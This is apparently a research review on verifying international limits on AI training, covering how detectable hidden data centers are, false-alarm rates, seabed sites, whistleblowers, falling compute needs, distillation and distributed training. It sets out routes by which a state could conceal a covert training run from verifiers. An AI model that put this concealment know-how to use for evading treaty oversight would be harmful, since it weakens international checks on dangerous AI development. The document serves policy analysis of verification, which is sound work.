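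Wasil and colleagues accept that no single method is foolproof and propose combining several, so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. That makes sense for a site that looks like a warehouse but uses as much electricity as a small town. It works less well for small sites, because a smaller site needs less cooling, less power and fewer staff, which makes all the methods less effective at once.

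### Too many alarms

A verifier has to investigate every alert, so false alarms may limit a search more than missed sites do. Clymer's false alarm rate is unknown, but suppose a detection method wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. Roughly 800 data centers (near the middle of Pilz and Heim's range) draw more than 10 megawatts, and the method would wrongly flag about 40 of them. About 20,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms.

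If one further site is violating the agreement and the method always flags violators, one alert in 41 is real in the larger size class, and one in 1,001 is real when the search extends to 0.1 megawatts. An international inspectorate could reasonably make 41 visits, but it would be much harder to get states to accept a thousand, given that Wasil and colleagues expect some to see even ordinary on-site inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty.

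A second test would reduce false alarms if its errors were independent of the first test's. If each test wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, both would flag only 0.25%, which would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to 50. But if each test catches 80% of real violators, only 64% would be flagged by both, so a verifier who required both flags would miss more violators. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. A refrigerated warehouse's large cooling units may make it look like a data center in a photograph, and they also make its electricity demand flat, like a data center's.

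Even the figure of 1,000 is optimistic, because it counts only data centers. A search for small sites would also have to include ordinary commercial buildings, and at the same 5% rate, a million of them would produce 50,000 false alarms. Getting back to 40 would require a rate of 0.004%, and no published test comes close to showing that a classifier can achieve that.

If states declared their AI data centers under an agreement, verifiers could remove those from the list of candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if verifiers also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began. A thousand inspections spread over the first few years would be more realistic than a thousand every year.

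### If the builder is hiding

The 10-megawatt limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say they can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are deliberately concealed, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The detection methods at these sizes depend on visible equipment and power use, and a determined state could weaken both signals. Production records can't rule out such sites either. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million AI chips would still have no known owner after further tracing, about ten times as many as the largest site in that range would need.

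This range reflects a lack of evidence more than any measured failure. Koopmanschap and Barten list concealment among the subjects they have not investigated enough. Nobody has published a proper test, in which one team tries to hide a site, or at least a realistic imitation, and another searches for it without knowing the location. As far as anyone has reported, the owners of the data centers in Clymer's sample weren't hiding them.

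The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used judgement to estimate how much of the world's AI compute China could obtain by secretly diverting chips, starting a year before a deal with the United States, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group's 80% interval was 0.1% to 1.4%, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. The post itself says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

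Governments may know more, because they have better satellites and can recruit agents. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". It evidently wants them to do more, but an outside organisation can't know exactly what they already do. A major power could be able to detect sites well below 10 megawatts, but there isn't enough public evidence to determine how far below.

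*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* argues that human inspectors alone could enforce an agreement, much as they do at nuclear enrichment sites. Such sites are very hard to hide, and if a state refuses to admit inspectors, others can respond with pressure or force. The comparison is reasonable for a 100-megawatt campus but not for a container of 100 chips. Inspectors won't ask to see a container they don't know about, so there would be no refusal for other states to respond to.

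### Data centers on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the most detailed public study of any one hiding place. It examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater and whether anyone would notice. It relies on engineering data and rough calculations, with no field measurements.

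Underwater data centers exist, but they are small. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts and had no GPUs, the type of chip used for AI training. The training site in the study would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much. Teague and colleagues calculate that, with larger units of 2 megawatts each, the site would need 75 to 100 units and cover 1.7 to 9 hectares.

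They found that power and cooling would be manageable. Submarine cables already carry more than enough electricity, and seawater is an excellent coolant. Repairs are the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many of the usual repairs require a technician to unplug a part or clean a cable.

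Natick's servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable servers on land, which Microsoft attributed partly to the dry nitrogen inside the cylinder. But the failed servers stayed out of use until Microsoft raised the cylinder, and nitrogen wouldn't prevent the faults in optical connections that disrupt large training runs. A state could install many spare chips and connections, but this would be expensive and take a long time.

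In most open coastal waters, Teague and colleagues expect a site's heat to warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius, so satellites would probably detect it only in shallow or calm water. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite that can pick out individual buildings on land, isn't much help because it measures an infrared band unsuited to precise sea temperatures. Satellites with suitable instruments produce much coarser images.

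Sound is somewhat more useful. Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, 100 or 120 hertz, and underwater sensors could pick this up from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. This range is a rough estimate because the assumed loudness alone could be wrong by 15 decibels in either direction. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so the sensors would probably have to be inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so a verifier would probably have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm that the source was a data center. The agreement would need to allow this.

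Such a site is easiest to detect during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. The sealed hulls would come from a similarly small number of shipyards, and satellites can watch both the ships and the shipyards. This method fails if the state finishes construction before monitoring starts, although ships returning to the same spot for repairs might still reveal the site.

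Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is unlikely to choose the seabed, because it could hide a training run more easily underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines. Their argument is convincing but not very reassuring for verifiers, because it depends on there being easier options on land, which the study discusses only briefly and nobody has examined publicly in the same detail.

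### People who might talk

Any of the people who build, supply or run a hidden site may tell a foreign government or an inspector about it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include protections for whistleblowers and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Two would also monitor where AI researchers work.

Unlike images, a good tip can supply an address, which saves the verifier from sorting through thousands of similar buildings. An insider may also know what the chips are doing, which images can't show. Tips can be useful even when no cooling equipment is visible, so human sources could expose a small site that every other method would miss.

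Small projects employ fewer people who could talk. If, for illustration, each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people does is 1 − 0.99^*n*. Exposure is almost certain with 1,000 people, but the chance falls to 63% with 100 and about 10% with 10. The real drop may be steeper, because someone who needs only ten people can choose the ten most loyal. Koopmanschap and Barten add that small sites have a lower public profile and leave fewer traces in documents.

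Tips can also be wrong or deliberately misleading. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also spread so much disinformation and noise that human sources will become more important. The article is about espionage in general and doesn't discuss AI treaties, but disinformation could also burden a treaty's reporting system, since a state might submit false reports about a rival to use up inspections.

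How often insiders would expose a secret AI project is as uncertain as how well satellites would find it. Treaty designers can make exposure more likely by offering insiders rewards, asylum and a safe way to report. These measures would matter most for sites below 10 megawatts, where the other methods are weakest, but they would help much less against a project of ten people who all want it to succeed.

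## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

The rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves largely determines how soon a dangerous training run will fit in an inconspicuous container instead of needing a visible campus. Scher and Thiergart assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year, but other estimates range from about 1.5-fold to 60-fold. The data are poor, and the estimates measure different things.

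### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure this fall is to pick an old result and see how much compute it takes to repeat it with newer methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, a developer could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. The requirement had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

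If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ *r*^*t*

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3-fold each year, a result that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 ÷ 3^5, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, five years later. A 100-day run would then need about 120 H100s instead of about 29,000, and better chips would shrink the site further.

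The measured rate of decline depends on which old result researchers choose as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Easy targets make progress look slow because early developers could reach them just by using more compute.

Language models are harder to measure because developers often don't publish training compute, and most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within a few years. Some researchers take the models that reached a given score with the least compute and draw a trend line through them over time. This takes few assumptions but usually leaves only a handful of models to work with. Others fit a statistical model to many systems at once, relating performance to compute and date. This uses more of the data, but the result can be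 badly wrong if the assumed relationship is wrong.

### From three times a year to sixty

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to the performance of 230 language models, measured mostly by how well they predicted text. The data cover only pre-training, from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data. The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who has worked on rival estimates, argued that this could strongly bias the result in either direction.

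Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to include newer models. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. After fitting this to 1,324 scores, they related each model's capability to its training compute:

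capability = *k* × ln(FLOP) + *b*

The number *k* measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and *b* measures the quality of its methods. Leading developers improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* from Meta's Llama models, which share data and methods within each generation but differ in size. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

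The weak point is *k*, which rests on three Llama generations of four models each. The two older generations imply a 4- or 5-fold reduction per year, and Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold reduction. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also fitted lines through the models that used the least compute, which gave about a 10-fold reduction per year, with individual results from 2 to 400.

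The highest estimate is by Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty with the 10^24 limit. In late 2025 he grouped models released since 2023 by their average score on ten benchmarks and fitted a trend line through the models trained with the least compute at each level. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and 57-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to levels with better data. Epoch AI lists his overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

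Scher measured how fast developers catch up with a capability level that someone has already reached. Followers have an advantage over the first developer because they know the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher counted models that had learned from stronger ones, which Ho and colleagues left out of their main estimate, and gains from post-training, which were outside the scope of the 2024 paper. His question is close to the one a verifier would ask about a capability that already exists somewhere, but his estimate is less useful for judging how little compute a developer could have used to get there first.

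Critics pointed out that if the first model to reach a level wasted compute, the next one will look extremely efficient. One critic blamed the high result on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for weaker methods with more compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. These models therefore weren't the main cause, and the critic withdrew the claim.

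Other objections are harder to answer. Developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and the test questions have had more time to leak into the training data. Newer models also tend to reason at length before they answer, so running them takes more compute, which offsets some of the savings in training. Scher thinks this extra compute is usually too small to stop someone who wants to do harm.

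The two sides made fairly close predictions. Scher predicted that by September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, using only about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. His critic guessed 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction in a year, but warned that the benchmark scores would exaggerate the real progress.

Any method that fits a trend to only a few models can produce absurd results. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

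Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 paper and the benchmark study, has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that his best guess is a roughly 10-fold reduction in compute each year, including gains from post-training. His 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess could change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction per year | Range | Time for a hundredfold fall |
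|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5 to 64× | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, distilled models excluded | 6× | 1 to 50× | 2.6 years |
| Ho's later guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2 to 50× | 2 years |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× | 2 to 200× (around his overall guess of 20×) | 1.7 years |
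| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 57× | As above | 1.1 years |

A hundredfold fall would cut the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, the limit in the strictest draft. At the central estimates, this would take about one to four years. At the low ends of the ranges, it would take much longer.

Post-training could be the largest gap in these figures. Developers publish little about how much compute it takes, so nobody has measured a reliable trend, but the gains can be large. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and the extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. Part of the improvement came from running o1 for longer on each question.

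### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Ho himself doubts that algorithms alone could have improved so fast. About six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so if efficiency rose 10-fold a year, the newer model's methods would be a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the gains by training small language models with an older design, the LSTM, and with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They then swapped the transformer's newer components for older ones. Most of the individual changes saved less than half the compute. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains together would have predicted 21.7 times less.

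Better data and some other improvements couldn't be tested, so their effects were estimated from other studies. Including those estimates, the total gain was about 76 times. The 2024 paper had implied a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

Much of the gap disappears if the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each design, where the error is how badly the model predicts text, minus the part no model could avoid:

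LSTM error = 39.7 × FLOP^−0.067

transformer error = 86.2 × FLOP^−0.093

The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases. To reach the same error, an LSTM needs more compute than a transformer by a factor that grows roughly as FLOP^0.28, where FLOP is the size of the LSTM run. Each tenfold increase in that run therefore multiplies the factor by about 1.9. In the experiments, the factor was 7.9 at one level of error and 29 at a lower level, where the LSTM run was about a hundred times larger.

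Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from two changes whose benefits grow with compute, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

An earlier version of the paper had higher totals. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports them as 21,400 times from 2017 to 2025 for developers whose compute kept growing, but 155 times for someone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* shows that the totals were higher partly because the earlier version extended the curves further, to 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

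Over eight years, those totals are gains of about 3.5 times a year along the growing frontier and 1.9 times a year at constant compute. But Epoch AI converts almost the same frontier total into only 2.23 times a year, which implies a period of about twelve years and would make the gain at constant compute about 1.5 times a year. The longer period seems fairer, because the LSTM used for comparison was already available in 2012. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a similar 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed.

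These results extrapolate very far from small experiments, which ran on eight older graphics chips for three days and used no more than about 10^18 FLOP each. Even if the small-scale measurements are accurate, a 25% change in the gap between the exponents could move the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also say that LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning, since few people have tried to scale them up.

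The finding means that better methods helped small trainers less than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20 times at 10^16 FLOP, which is less than the improvement in chips over a similar period. But a 10^16 FLOP run is tiny, since a single H100 can do 100 times as much, 10^18 FLOP, in about 40 minutes. A violator who trains at 10^24 FLOP with a few hundred H100s is using more compute than the notable models of 2023 in this analysis, and so would get most of the benefit of better methods.

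At any fixed level of performance, switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed once, by a fixed factor. The saving seemed to grow every year because it is larger for larger models, and leading developers kept training larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

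If this is right, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by less than a factor of 3 each year unless researchers keep finding new methods. Forethought infers that a fixed limit on training runs would stay effective for longer than treaty designers have assumed.

There are good reasons not to rely on that. Ho thinks models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which suggests that developers are getting more out of better data. They now filter and rewrite their training text heavily, and spend billions on it. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data improvements, some of which may even favour small trainers. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering helps small runs but becomes counterproductive at very large scales.

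The list of gains that grow with size may also be incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, double efficiency at any scale. Forethought cites two studies that found much larger gains that increase with compute, one 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. If so, these designs would help a violator at 10^24 FLOP more than Gundlach and colleagues' total suggests.

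### Smaller models that caught up

Comparing individual models avoids some of the statistical problems, though it is easy to cherry-pick them. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 (2020) with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (August 2025). Both took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the newer model's score. It finds that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. This is slower than Scher's estimate, perhaps because it covers five years and a single test.

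A faster case comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, which released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months later. Scher estimates that training the newer model took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth as much as the older one, and it did better on benchmarks. At that pace, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall 40-fold in a year.

The newer model reasons before it answers, which gives it an advantage but produces so much text that the model costs more to run than the older one. But Scher also compared the two models as they were before post-training, and their scores were very close. Most of the tenfold saving therefore seems to come from pre-training.

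The training run for Qwen2.5-72B used about eight times the compute that the strictest draft treaty would allow. Less than eight months later, Alibaba reached the same level of capability with a run slightly below the limit. A run of that size would take about 220 H100s for 100 days and draw 0.3 megawatts of power.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This lag is a poor measure of how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, because the developers of open models may have used as much compute as the leaders. The lag still matters to verifiers because once a developer publishes a dangerous model, a violator doesn't have to pre-train one and needs only enough chips to run or adapt it.

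### Copying a stronger model

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance but took 3% as much compute to train.

The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT and to produce the outputs that DistilBERT learned from. Treaty limits that count only the final run would also leave out this kind of compute. For a violator, though, the 3% is the relevant number if someone else has already trained the stronger model.

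Distillation can make an existing capability cheaper to reproduce, but is much less useful for reaching a new one. Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation won't produce capabilities beyond those of the 10^25 models. If states ban large runs before anyone has built a dangerous model, a violator has no teacher model to copy and has to rely on better methods and data. But if a company or a licensed project already has such a model, the compute needed to match it could drop sharply as soon as an outsider can collect enough of its answers.

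Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say this kind of copying already happens on a large scale. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that wants the US government to stop the practice, collects their claims. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In one case, a network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

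An outside researcher estimated that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek had used about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in the post-training of its R1 model. An equal split of the exchanges would give each company 8 to 21 times as much, which is less than CNAS's claim that each share would exceed DeepSeek's total "by orders of magnitude". It is still a lot of material, and the companies could choose questions to target the skills they wanted.

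How much the copying helped is unknown. Measuring it would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this. CNAS argues that competitive companies wouldn't put so much effort into copying if it didn't help, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how much it helped.

For the same reason, nobody can say how much of Scher's figure of 16 to 60 times a year comes from distillation. Distillation probably doesn't account for all of it, because Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled and still found a sixfold reduction. But some distilled models may have remained in their data, because developers often don't disclose whether they used another model's outputs.

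An AI company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning, checking who its customers are and limiting how many queries they can make. These measures don't affect a violator who finds a better training method independently. They also don't protect a model that has been openly released, since anyone can query it on their own hardware as often as they like.

### What benchmark scores leave out

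All these estimates use benchmark scores or text prediction, but the treaties are meant to prevent dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are often unrealistic and that their selection probably favours mathematics and reasoning. A newer model that matches an older one on these tests with less training compute may still be worse at long, messy tasks, such as planning an attack or running a research project. If so, the compute needed for dangerous capabilities has fallen less than estimated.

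CNAS reports that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain the difference, since coding skills may be easier to copy. But Chinese developers may also have chosen to concentrate on useful skills, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Benchmarks can also make a model look safer than it is. Epoch AI points out that tools such as a web browser or a coding environment greatly improve what a model can do without further training. A test of the model without those tools would miss this improvement. A violator could train below a compute threshold and make up part of the lost capability with better tools or more computing time per task.

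A single capability score is especially unhelpful if the danger lies in one narrow skill. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involves images. A developer who cared only about hacking or biology might reach a dangerous level with a smaller training run than a general-purpose model would need. But some skills may appear only in models with broad abilities, in which case specialising wouldn't reduce the compute needed by much.

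To measure how fast the compute needed to reach a dangerous skill threshold falls, researchers would need a realistic test of that skill and results from many models with known training compute. They could not use the latest closed models, whose training compute they do not know. General benchmarks do not test the dangerous skill itself, but they provide a long series of scores.

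## Better chips and training spread over several sites

A training run that reaches a given capability would get harder to detect even if the FLOP it needs never fell, because better chips reduce the electricity, cooling and money it takes. New training methods could make detection harder still by letting a developer spread one run over several buildings.

### What a newer chip saves

The records for the largest AI campuses give a rough idea of how fast chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the record for compute grows about 3.3 times a year and the record for IT power about 2.3 times, which implies about 1.4 times as much compute per watt each year. The plausible range for compute growth, 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, would put that improvement anywhere between nothing and 2.2-fold. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because an analyst who overestimates a site's power will usually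 overestimate its chips too. But the data cover only about two years and depend on which chips a handful of companies bought.

Computing is also getting cheaper. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* prices a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at $3 million, or about $42,000 each. A GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so it provides about 1.9 times as much computing per dollar. Nvidia announced the two chips two years apart, which would make the improvement about 1.4 times a year, though two rounded prices are weak evidence of a trend.

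The table shows what this means for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per H100 and 2.7 kilowatts per GB200. The GB200 figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that a 10-gigawatt cluster would hold about 3.7 million of them.

| Chip | Number format | Chips needed | Facility power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 2,900 | 3.8 MW | $91 million |
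| GB200 | 16-bit | 1,160 | 3.1 MW | $48 million |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,450 | 1.9 MW | $45 million |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 580 | 1.6 MW | $24 million |

The newer chip roughly halves the cost but cuts the power by less than a fifth. Two years of efficiency improving at 1.4 times a year would have halved the power too. The two power figures come from different estimates and may not include the same overheads. If an H100 needs only 1 kilowatt, the power saving disappears. The number format matters more than the chip, since training with 8-bit numbers halves the size of the site with either chip.

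Sites below about 10 megawatts seem hard to find by satellite, whatever chips they contain. Today a 10-megawatt site can complete about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If compute per watt grew by a factor of 1.4 a year for ten years, the same size of site could complete about 10^27 FLOP in the same time, which is the ceiling in the most permissive plans. That growth rate is extrapolated from a two-year record. At a factor of 1.2 a year, the figure would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

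Lower prices also increase the number of possible violators. At the GB200 price, the chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $5 million, which many companies and some universities could afford.

### Why the largest campuses still grow

More efficient chips haven't made the largest sites smaller, because developers use them to do larger runs. As a rough approximation:

growth in power = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar ÷ growth in FLOP per watt

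If the last two both grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, they cancel out and power demand grows as fast as spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at a factor of 4 for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The record for a single campus has grown more slowly, partly because a company can divide its spending among several sites.

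The immediate obstacle to further growth may be the supply of electricity at a single site. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the obstacle. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI cites projections that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. A company that can't get that much power at one site may try to link several.

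### What ties a run to one place

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the data. After every batch, each group calculates how it would adjust the parameters. The groups must exchange and average these adjustments before any of them can start the next batch. One slow or broken chip can therefore hold up the whole run, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

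Exchanging updates between training sites takes far too long over an ordinary internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works this out for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and takes about 235,000 updates to train. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each update would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

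Large companies can overcome slow connections between sites with better cables. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 over several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt run across 23 hypothetical sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The sites would need about five seconds to process each batch. With 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, they could exchange their results in under a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5% longer than on a single campus. Although each link would need 30 times the capacity of a transatlantic cable, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

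That design gets around a shortage of power but does little to hide a run. Each of the 23 sites would be at least 30 times the size at which recognition becomes difficult, and someone would have to dig trenches between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such networks from training by a community of participants over the internet. It traces both to methods that greatly reduce how much data the chips must exchange, but only the internet version requires those methods.

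### Exchanging less

The best-known of these methods is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without contacting the others. The sites then combine their work:

average change = average over all sites of (parameters before − parameters after)

new parameters = old parameters − step size × average change

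DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous change to the parameters, which improves the result. All the sites then continue from the new parameters. In tests of DiLoCo, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cut the data they sent by a factor of up to 500.

Later versions also reduce the peak load on the connection. Streaming DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time, continues training during the transfer, and rounds the exchanged numbers to 4 bits, according to Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 398*. In Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's 2026 version, the sites no longer wait for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

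*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports simulations with eight data centers in which the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. In real training runs, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can usually provide.

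The method also works with chips of different speeds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's own chips in one run. The slowest sites lagged the fastest by at least 18%, but the model performed as well as one trained with every site waiting for the slowest. Older chips therefore stay useful for longer, and a verifier can't ignore them when a new generation arrives.

Estimates of the loss in efficiency differ. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a sixfold penalty. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no loss with eight sites, on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. Both findings could be right, because a 1.5-fold difference in compute changes benchmark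 scores only slightly. But these experiments involved at most a handful of sites and models far smaller than the frontier.

### What people have trained over the internet

Most of the public record on training spread over several sites comes from small companies that want to pool spare chips. The table lists their largest runs with usable figures, and Grok 4 for comparison. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the common rule of six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

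| Run | Parameters | Total FLOP | Sites | Time lost to communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 | 18% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | Several, over the internet | No figure |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 17 on average | 5.5% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | No figure | 5 × 10^26 | Large data center | Not applicable |

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever. The run was large, but the resulting model scored only 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

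Covenant-72B is the best evidence that training spread over several sites can produce a decent model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run open to anyone with suitable hardware, including at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Participants were paid through a blockchain, which also coordinated the work. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.5% for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in one data center with slightly more compute. K2 did better on some other tests. The two models were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of spreading out the chips.

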